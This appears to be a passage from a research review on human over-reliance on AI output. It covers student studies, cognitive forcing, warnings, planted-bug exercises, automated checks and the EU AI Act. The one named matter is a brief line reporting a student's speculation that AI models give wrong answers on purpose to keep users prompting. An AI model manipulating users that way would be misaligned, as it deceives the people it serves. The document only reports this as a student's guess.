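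The study doesn't show whether weaker students missed more errors, because Hutchison and colleagues did not compare students by experience. They also did not report what share of the planted errors students accepted overall. The closest proxy for skill is how many of the exercise's 26 tests each student's program passed. Its correlation with accepting planted errors was only −0.17, and with 55 students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.42 to +0.10.

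### Trust, routine use and habits of thinking

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 299 STEM students at five North American universities, collected between April and June 2025. The survey covered students' habits across their coursework rather than in one exercise. Students rated how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits of their own: reflection (noticing gaps in one's understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) and critical thinking (questioning claims and considering alternatives).

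The statistical model first combines each student's answers to related questions into a single score, such as one for reflection, and then estimates how the scores are related. A coefficient of −0.66 between AI use and reflection means that students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection.

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
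|---|---|
| More trust, more routine use | +0.64 |
| More routine use, less reflection | −0.66 |
| More routine use, less need for understanding | −0.21 |
| More routine use, less critical thinking | −0.41 |

Earlier experience with AI did not seem to protect students. Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference in any of these links between the more and less experienced halves of their sample, or between students in earlier and later years of study. But with about 150 students in each half, the coefficient for critical thinking would have had to differ by roughly 0.2 to be statistically significant, so experience could still offer some protection.

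Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and heavier users reported weaker habits. The model therefore links these traits to weaker habits through AI use. It doesn't show that the same amount of AI use affects these students more than others. The sizes of these indirect links are also doubtful, because each should roughly equal the product of the two links that form it. The link between confidence with computers and AI use is at most about 0.14, and the link between AI use and reflection is −0.66. Their product is about −0.09, but the paper reports −0.17.

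*How Students and Teachers Worldwide Are Adapting to AI* (2025), a report from the University of Southern California's Center for Generative AI and Society, seems to show the opposite. In its survey of more than 1,000 US students, those who felt confident in their abilities or were good at searching the internet were less likely to rely on AI. The two surveys may have measured different kinds of confidence, since a student can be comfortable with computers but unsure about chemistry.

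### Why one survey cannot show the direction

Choudhuri and colleagues chose the direction of each link from theory before they fitted the model, and the data can't confirm that choice. With only two standardised scores, the coefficient is their correlation, so it would be the same whether AI use weakened critical thinking or weak critical thinking led to AI use. Students who dislike puzzling things out may turn to AI to avoid it. Boredom or overload could also produce both, by making students reflect less and use AI more.

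Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, but also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle," in which students who hand over their thinking become less able to do it and so hand over more. Researchers would have to measure the same students several times to observe this cycle. The randomised trials make part of the cycle plausible, but they tested knowledge and recall, not habits that form over years.

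The survey also didn't measure checking. A student might score low on need for understanding and still test every piece of code, or enjoy thinking about ideas but never verify a reference.

### Ten weeks of students' prompts

Shakiba and Chaffey examined the prompts students wrote in a first-year software engineering course that the two taught at the University of Sydney. The 145 students planned and built an app using tools that require little hand-written code. The course allowed AI and taught students how to use it. Each week, students had to submit a journal of their AI conversations or declare that they had not used AI. The journals carried no marks. Over ten weeks, 105 students submitted 962 prompts, which Shakiba and Chaffey sorted by what the student contributed.

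| What the prompt did | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Handed over the problem, for example by pasting in the assignment | 15.8% |
| Asked a general factual question | 25.1% |
| Asked for a specific part, such as a formula | 17.9% |
| Asked for a part and stated what it had to satisfy | 5.3% |
| Presented existing work and asked for a diagnosis or evaluation | 12.4% |
| Explored alternative designs | 23.6% |

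Shakiba and Chaffey conclude that 84 percent of prompts showed some contribution from the student. That figure is generous because it includes general questions such as "What is a primary key?" Together, these questions and the prompts that handed over the problem made up 41 percent of prompts. But Shakiba and Chaffey judged each prompt by itself, so a bare "fix it" counted as handing over the problem even if the student had just explained it in detail. The largest uncertainty is what students left out of their journals. They may have been least willing to log the conversations in which the AI did everything.

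The same student often used AI in very different ways. Among 27 students who kept journals regularly, the typical student wrote five of the six kinds of prompt. Twenty-one handed a problem over to the AI at least once, but only six wrote that kind of prompt most often.

Shakiba and Chaffey numbered the six kinds from 0 to 5 and found that 68 percent of the variation lay within students and 32 percent between them. The 68 percent is what remained after they adjusted for the stage of the project, so the stage can't explain it. They nevertheless take the result to mean that the stage mattered more than the student.

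The 32 percent applies to single prompts, but these students wrote an average of about 22 each, and chance variation largely cancels out over that many. If each prompt varied independently, about 90 percent of the variation in students' averages would reflect lasting differences between them (0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.68/22.5) = 0.91). So although nearly everyone mixed different uses, some students consistently contributed more than others.

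The stage of the project also mattered. Design exploration made up 48 percent of prompts in the first week of journals, when students were working out what the app should do, but about 10 percent in the second half of the course. Requests to diagnose or evaluate existing work rose from 6 to 18 percent, presumably because students had work to examine by then.

### How much deadlines matter

Students handed over the problem in 19.8 percent of prompts in weeks with a deadline or quiz and 13.3 percent in other weeks. Shakiba and Chaffey then accounted for the fact that some students wrote far more prompts than others, which could distort this comparison. After that adjustment, the odds of handing over the problem were 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.75. Starting from 13.3 percent, that interval corresponds to about 12 to 21 percent of prompts in deadline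 weeks. Among the 27 regular journal-keepers, 12 handed over a larger share of prompts in deadline weeks, 8 a smaller share and 7 the same. The effect was therefore weak or absent in this course, although the data don't rule out a moderate one.

Students often blame deadlines for their reliance on AI. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, used surveys and focus groups to study 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Teams had to design and build a full web application, often with tools they had never used. Some said they asked AI instead of a teammate or teacher because they were short of time. When a moderator asked what they did with AI information they couldn't verify, one student answered "Cross your fingers," and four others nodded. Another, also short of time, checked one AI model's answer by asking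 a second model, which gave much the same answer.

Both studies can be right. If students feel short of time all term, comparing deadline weeks with other weeks will miss most of the effect. The Victoria students also had a harder project and less familiar tools, and focus groups can't show how common their experience was.

Time pressure may also affect some students much more than others. In a supplement to its survey of UK students, the higher-education website Wonkhe (2026) reported that 40 percent of AI users who qualified for a bursary called time pressure and deadlines a major factor in how they used AI, compared with 17 percent of those who didn't qualify. A class average could fail to show such a difference.

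### When students call the output perfect

In the Sydney journals, students also judged each answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) reports that they rated 82 percent of the 962 outputs as perfect and 17 percent as having minor flaws, and found major hallucinations in only five.

In the 172 cases where students reported a flaw, they usually objected that the output didn't suit their project, for instance as too generic or too complicated. They identified a factual, logical or technical mistake in only 29 cases. Judging whether an answer suits the project is useful, and beginners may find it easier than spotting mistakes because they know the project better than the technology.

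Nobody independently checked the outputs, so we can't tell how many mistakes the students missed. If 5 percent of the outputs contained a mistake of this kind, there were about 48, and students reported at most 60 percent of them. If 20 percent did, there were about 192, and students reported at most 15 percent. The journal may also have discouraged students from reporting flaws, because they then had to describe what they had done about each one.

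Students were 0.43 points less confident in their evaluation, on a five-point scale, when they had found a minor flaw. They were therefore most confident about outputs in which they had noticed nothing wrong, including any whose mistakes they had missed.

### Future exams and teachers' guidance

For *Trained to stop learning* (2026), Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions and held focus groups with student representatives to learn what made students use AI more or less carefully. Thirty-eight percent of those surveyed said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources. AI use was not among the strongest predictors of this. Students who thought their course mainly rewarded finished work used AI at about twice the rate of those who thought it valued their reasoning.

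In one focus group, a mathematics student with an upcoming exam said she needed to understand her assignments and couldn't let AI do them for her. A computing student at the same university, whose module had only coursework, described working on "autopilot." A biomedical science student said that before an exam they argued with the AI and had it set quizzes, but for coursework they just wanted help to finish.

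These accounts fit the cost model, because an exam gives students a reason to value what they learn from checking. But the mathematics and computing students differed in subject as well as assessment, and none of these accounts shows how most students behave. In *Trained to stop learning*, an article about the same research, Dickinson and Marshall overstate the evidence when they say that assessment design "determines" whether students use AI to learn. The full report more cautiously calls assessment design the factor most strongly associated with whether they do.

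Students who care only about the grade may check AI output more narrowly. A finance student averaging 80 percent told Wonkhe that in subjects they disliked, they used AI as much as possible and limited their own work to checking for hallucinations, bias and other problems that might lower the grade. If those checks work, this student isn't over-relying on AI, but may still be learning little.

Teachers' guidance may also affect how students use AI. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (McQuiston, 2025) reports that most students in the University of Southern California survey used AI to get quick answers with little effort. Those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were significantly more likely to use it to clarify ideas and build skills. The encouragement may have changed their habits, but students who already wanted to learn may also have been more likely to ask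 for advice or remember it.

Both surveys suggest that students respond to what their courses ask of them, and that carelessness therefore doesn't explain all unchecked work. But neither survey compared the influence of assessment or guidance with a measure of carelessness, so they don't show which matters more. The randomised trials that steered how learners used AI provide stronger, though mixed, evidence that guidance can help.

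### The students least able to notice an error

The safety concern is that students who know little about a subject will accept wrong answers from AI, learn less as a result, and later be unable to check AI's work when mistakes matter more. The evidence that these students accept wrong answers is much better than the evidence for the other two effects.

Researchers directly observed students accepting wrong suggestions in both Clover and the eye-tracking study by Prather and colleagues. The eye-tracking study also suggests that less prepared students are most at risk. The experiments with programmers gave mixed evidence on whether expertise helps. None of the course surveys tested students on faulty output, so they don't directly show which students are most vulnerable.

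About a quarter of the students in Wonkhe's survey belonged to a group that might be especially vulnerable. Its members were mostly young, many were in their first year, and only 15 percent felt very confident that they understood the work they submitted. They were also the most likely to use AI to understand concepts, so they may often ask for explanations they are poorly equipped to judge. Another group used AI just as much, but 71 percent of its members were very confident. A university that looked only at how much students used AI could not tell these groups apart. However, some students in the first group may understand more than they think.

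Some errors will be too hard for a beginner to find. Accepting one of these isn't over-reliance, but the student may still learn something false. A wrong formula in an assignment might lose the student a few marks, but a wrong explanation could do more harm if the student uses it to understand the next topic or judge the AI's next answer.

These losses are plausible, but none of the course studies followed students who had missed an error to see what they later misunderstood. The randomised trials mostly compared people with and without AI, so they can't show how much learning someone loses by missing a particular mistake.

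The last part of the concern, that these students will be worse at checking AI in their jobs, is an inference from these findings. The Sydney and Victoria studies each followed students for a single semester, the surveys questioned students only once, and none included a follow-up after graduation. In the Victoria study, Cassee and colleagues also found that some students who had stopped judging the AI's work began to do so again within the semester, once they had learned more about the technology. They said that a lecture and lab on working with AI and more relaxed deadlines had allowed them to do this.

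## Tests of ways to keep people checking

If people check too little or check the wrong things, designers can make them think before they accept an answer, warn them about errors, make checking easier, or have software do the checking. Teachers can also restrict the assistant or change the assessment. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly in single sessions.

### Making people think first

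Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Doctors already used versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in 6 of the 24 scored questions it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

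Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
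| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 percent, and all three worked about equally well. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, so the designs undid less than half of the harm from bad advice.

Forcing also made no detectable difference to accuracy over all the questions. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, we can infer from the table that people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing apparently made people reject some good advice too, and Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way.

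If the AI had been wrong on only 1 question in 20 and people had behaved the same way, they would have picked the right ingredient about 69 percent of the time with immediate suggestions and 65 percent with forcing. The 5-point loss on good advice is a rough estimate, but as AI becomes more reliable, even a small loss can outweigh the errors that forcing prevents.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the average ratings differed little. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated forcing 3.62 out of 5 and immediate suggestions 3.78, which is not a significant difference, though they did find forcing more complex. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong, which is better evidence of a trade-off between appeal and effectiveness.

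They also found that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't. This was true for the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement: when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions by 9 percentage points among people who enjoy such thinking and by 3 among the rest. But the two groups had similar gains in spotting the right ingredient to replace, at 21 and 17 points respectively.

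*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which De Jong and his colleagues used partial explanations to push people to reason for themselves. People engaged with the explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This kind of forcing may therefore help beginners least, since they often can't work out the answer alone.

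### Forcing in programming exercises

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven forcing designs on 82 students from a data structures course. In one design, students had to put scrambled lines of the AI's code in order. In another, before each line appeared, they answered a question about what the program should do next. After four exercises, everyone wrote two similar programs without AI.

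Students who had answered the step-by-step questions averaged 58 points, compared with about 32 for students who had simply received the code. But each group had only ten or eleven students, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then improved two of the designs and had 42 other students use both of them, as well as ordinary AI code.

| Design | Average time with the AI's code | Average score without AI | Correlation between confidence and score |
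|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 8 minutes | 58 | 0.16 |
| Step-by-step questions | 14 minutes | 55 | 0.26 |
| Tracing the code and predicting its values | 21 minutes | 64 | 0.15 |

The scores again did not differ significantly, and those for the step-by-step questions, the highest in the earlier study, were now the lowest. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still recommend these questions because only with this design was students' confidence significantly related to their scores. This is weak support, since with 42 students the gap between correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

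These studies tested forcing as a way to learn, and the AI's code was correct in nearly all the designs, so they don't show whether forcing helps programmers catch wrong code. One of the two forcing designs took roughly twice as long as reading the code freely, and the other took roughly three times as long. A student might accept that, but a developer with a deadline probably would not.

### Warnings

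One experiment found that a brief warning can help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Half of the advice was good and half was bad.

For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder improved the ratio between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice, but it did not detectably improve their final accuracy. On the estimates, it did not improve the ratio.

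Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the experiment could not show whether the reminder would keep working. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* says people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that users may take a phrase such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, which could increase their trust.

The cost model suggests another weakness of disclaimers that appear under every answer. They may remind people that errors happen, but they give no reason to check one answer rather than another. A warning about a particular kind of task can give that reason. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time overall but 30 percent of the time on date calculations. A user who checks only when the chance of error is at least 17 percent would ignore a warning about the overall rate but would check the dates if warned about them.

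Reminders and forcing could both lose their effect with repetition. De Jong warns that users may learn to respond to a prompt without thinking, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises the concern that experienced reviewers who must justify each approval will type meaningless text. Neither gives measurements, but people in Anthropic's test may have become less careful as they saw more permission prompts, which also interrupt the user and demand a decision.

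### Practising on planted errors

Planted errors can also give students practice in finding mistakes. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* with 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Students described what a program should do, and an AI wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, a second step usually added a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice. The instructions warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully.

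The planted bugs led more students to edit the code themselves. When the first code they received contained a planted bug, 68 percent edited it before asking the AI again, compared with 45 percent when it contained the AI's own mistake. Of the students who edited, 92 percent fixed the planted bug before sending another request, compared with 63 percent for the AI's own mistakes. The planted bugs were small changes to working code, while the AI's own mistakes often came from misunderstanding the task, so these results don't show that students notice planted bugs more easily.

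More importantly, students didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because the platform showed them the failed test when they ran the code. This gave them useful practice in locating and repairing errors, but in the experiment with silent defects, people often went wrong earlier, by not choosing a test that would reveal the error. Pădurean and colleagues also had no comparison group without planted bugs and did not measure whether students later got better at finding errors.

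The exercise could also teach students to distrust correct code. Only about 7 percent of the programs students responded to were correct, so a student who assumed every program was wrong would have been right about 93 percent of the time. The same assumption would serve students poorly with a tool that is usually right. In a questionnaire that revealed the bugs were deliberate, one student speculated that AI models in general give wrong answers so that users will keep sending prompts. A course could reduce the risk by leaving more programs correct, hiding the test results until students had decided whether to accept the code, and grading students on both accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code.

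Planted errors may also frustrate people. In the first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who had to find three or four errors in each program rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for students who received ordinary code. Each group had only eleven students, and the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for comparing designs. Several students said the planted errors confused them.

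*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a gentler approach, in which students see AI failures throughout a course and discuss them. Over several courses, the teacher saw students move from accepting most output to checking mainly when the stakes were high. Students may have changed because they learned more about the subject, and the paper calls for a randomised trial. It also notes that similar training against misinformation starts to lose its effect after about 13 days without a refresher.

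### Checks that are easier to aim

In the coding-agent experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty code when the supplied checks failed. Better tests could therefore help by revealing defects that the supplied checks missed. If the checks for the timetable task had included two back-to-back classes, participants would not have needed to think of that case themselves.

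No set of tests covers everything, so it may also help to list the requirements that the tests don't cover. A programmer who saw on the list that classes meeting at the same minute weren't tested would know what to try next. This suggestion is based on where people's checks went wrong, but none of the experiments described here measured whether such a list helps people find more defects.

Smaller changes could also make checking worthwhile where it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose an agent's change has ten parts that each take 5 minutes to check. A check finds half of all errors, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes. One part handles payments and has a 30 percent chance of containing an error, while the other nine have a 2 percent chance each.

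| What the user checks | Time spent | Expected time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All ten parts | 50 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Only the payments part | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

A user who has to check everything or nothing should check nothing. If the agent presents the parts separately, checking the payments part is worthwhile. The benefit depends on knowing which part is risky. Splitting a change into ten equally risky parts would help much less, and could hide errors in how the parts work together.

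Software can try to point out the parts of an answer that may be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested this by highlighting words that the AI had been less likely to choose. On the logic questions, highlighting made people better at resisting wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often, so the overall balance did not significantly improve. One likely reason is that a correct statement can contain unlikely words when there are many ways to phrase it, and a false statement can be made up entirely of words the model was very likely to choose.

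Explanations are most useful when they give the user something to test. The maze experiments described earlier support this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point, saying that "An explanation without a practical check is context." For code, an explanation might include an example input and its expected result, which a programmer can run in seconds.

### Letting software do the checking

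*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that systems should not make people do "work the system can perform mechanically." Software can run the same test a thousand times without getting tired, and Anthropic's automated check caught many more dangerous commands than people did.

The objection is that people may rely on this second system as uncritically as Skitka's students relied on their flight-simulator aid. For example, a programmer may take a green tick to mean that someone has already checked the code.

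Whether that makes the result worse depends on how good the software is. Suppose a programmer alone finds 39 percent of defects, as in the coding-agent experiment, and an automated check finds defects independently of the programmer.

| Defects the software finds | Total found if the programmer keeps checking | Total found if the programmer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 30% |
| 90% | 94% | 90% |

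The weaker software helps only if the programmer keeps checking. If the programmer stops, more defects get through than without the software. The stronger software greatly reduces the number of defects that get through, whether or not the programmer keeps checking. In practice, a person and an automated check may miss the same errors, in which case the person adds less than the table shows.

The software also needs a clear standard to test against. It can check that a program never deletes a customer's record, but not whether the customer wanted something else. Someone still has to set the requirements, and a user who no longer reads any code may find that harder to do well.

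### Assistants and assessments for students

Assistants that withhold full solutions leave students some of the work. In mathematics, the guarded tutor described earlier prevented most of the harm from AI but did not improve exam scores. *EduGuard* (2026) reports a small test of this idea in programming. Its tutor suggests small next steps, such as tracing a loop or predicting an output.

In a pilot with ten undergraduates, the over-reliance rate was 17 percent with EduGuard (confidence interval 8 to 29 percent) and 38 percent with an ordinary AI tutor (25 to 52 percent), so the intervals overlap slightly. Students also learned somewhat more in the short term with EduGuard. *EduGuard* also covers students who copy correct answers without thinking, so its over-reliance rate may not measure how often students accept wrong ones. With so few students, the pilot mainly shows that a larger trial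 would be practical. Even if this kind of tutor works, a student with a deadline can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

Teachers can use oral or supervised assessment whichever assistant students choose. A teacher can ask a student to explain a line of their program or predict what would happen if it changed, and a student who accepted the code without reading it will probably struggle. Wonkhe's interviews suggest that exams can motivate students, but none of the trials described here randomly assigned students to oral or supervised assessment and then measured how many AI errors they caught.

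Teaching students to test AI code is a more direct remedy because it addresses the step where people's checks most often fail. A teacher could give students a short description of a program and have them list the cases most likely to fail before they see the AI's code. The Auckland exercise comes closest to evaluating this approach, but its platform supplied the tests. The flight-simulator experiment suggests that instruction can help, though it reduced only errors of commission, not omission.

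### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. The Act does not specify what share of errors they must catch, so a provider could meet the awareness requirement with training or warnings that have little effect on behaviour.

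In education, the high-risk category covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. It would not normally include a general coding assistant that a student uses for homework, but it would include a system that grades the homework. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

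### Protecting the product or the learner

A remedy can keep errors out of a program without helping the programmer learn. The clearest case is when automated tests catch a beginner's bug and an agent fixes it. The program is safer, but the beginner has missed a chance to practise debugging. The programmers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI may have missed the same practice.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found a similar conflict when it compared people who built web pages using a coding agent with people who used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. The agent made people more productive, but they understood their code less well, scoring lower on three of the four types of question. A company that needs a web page might reasonably prefer the agent, and a teacher who assigns one as an exercise might reasonably prefer the chatbot.

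Conversely, withholding a solution or asking a question before each line may help a student learn, but it slows the work and doesn't correct errors the student misses. A hospital that depends on a program needs those errors found promptly, whether or not a junior programmer learns from them.

Researchers should therefore measure the two outcomes separately. Defects in the finished program show how well a remedy protects the product. For the learner, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) uses a more suitable test than a general quiz. It plants changes in code that people wrote themselves, wrote with AI or had never seen before, and checks whether they can find the changes.

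Some remedies might both catch defects and give students practice in checking. For example, a student could be required to write one test likely to expose a defect before an agent's code can go into a project. An automated check could then run afterwards, so that the student looks for errors before seeing what the software found.
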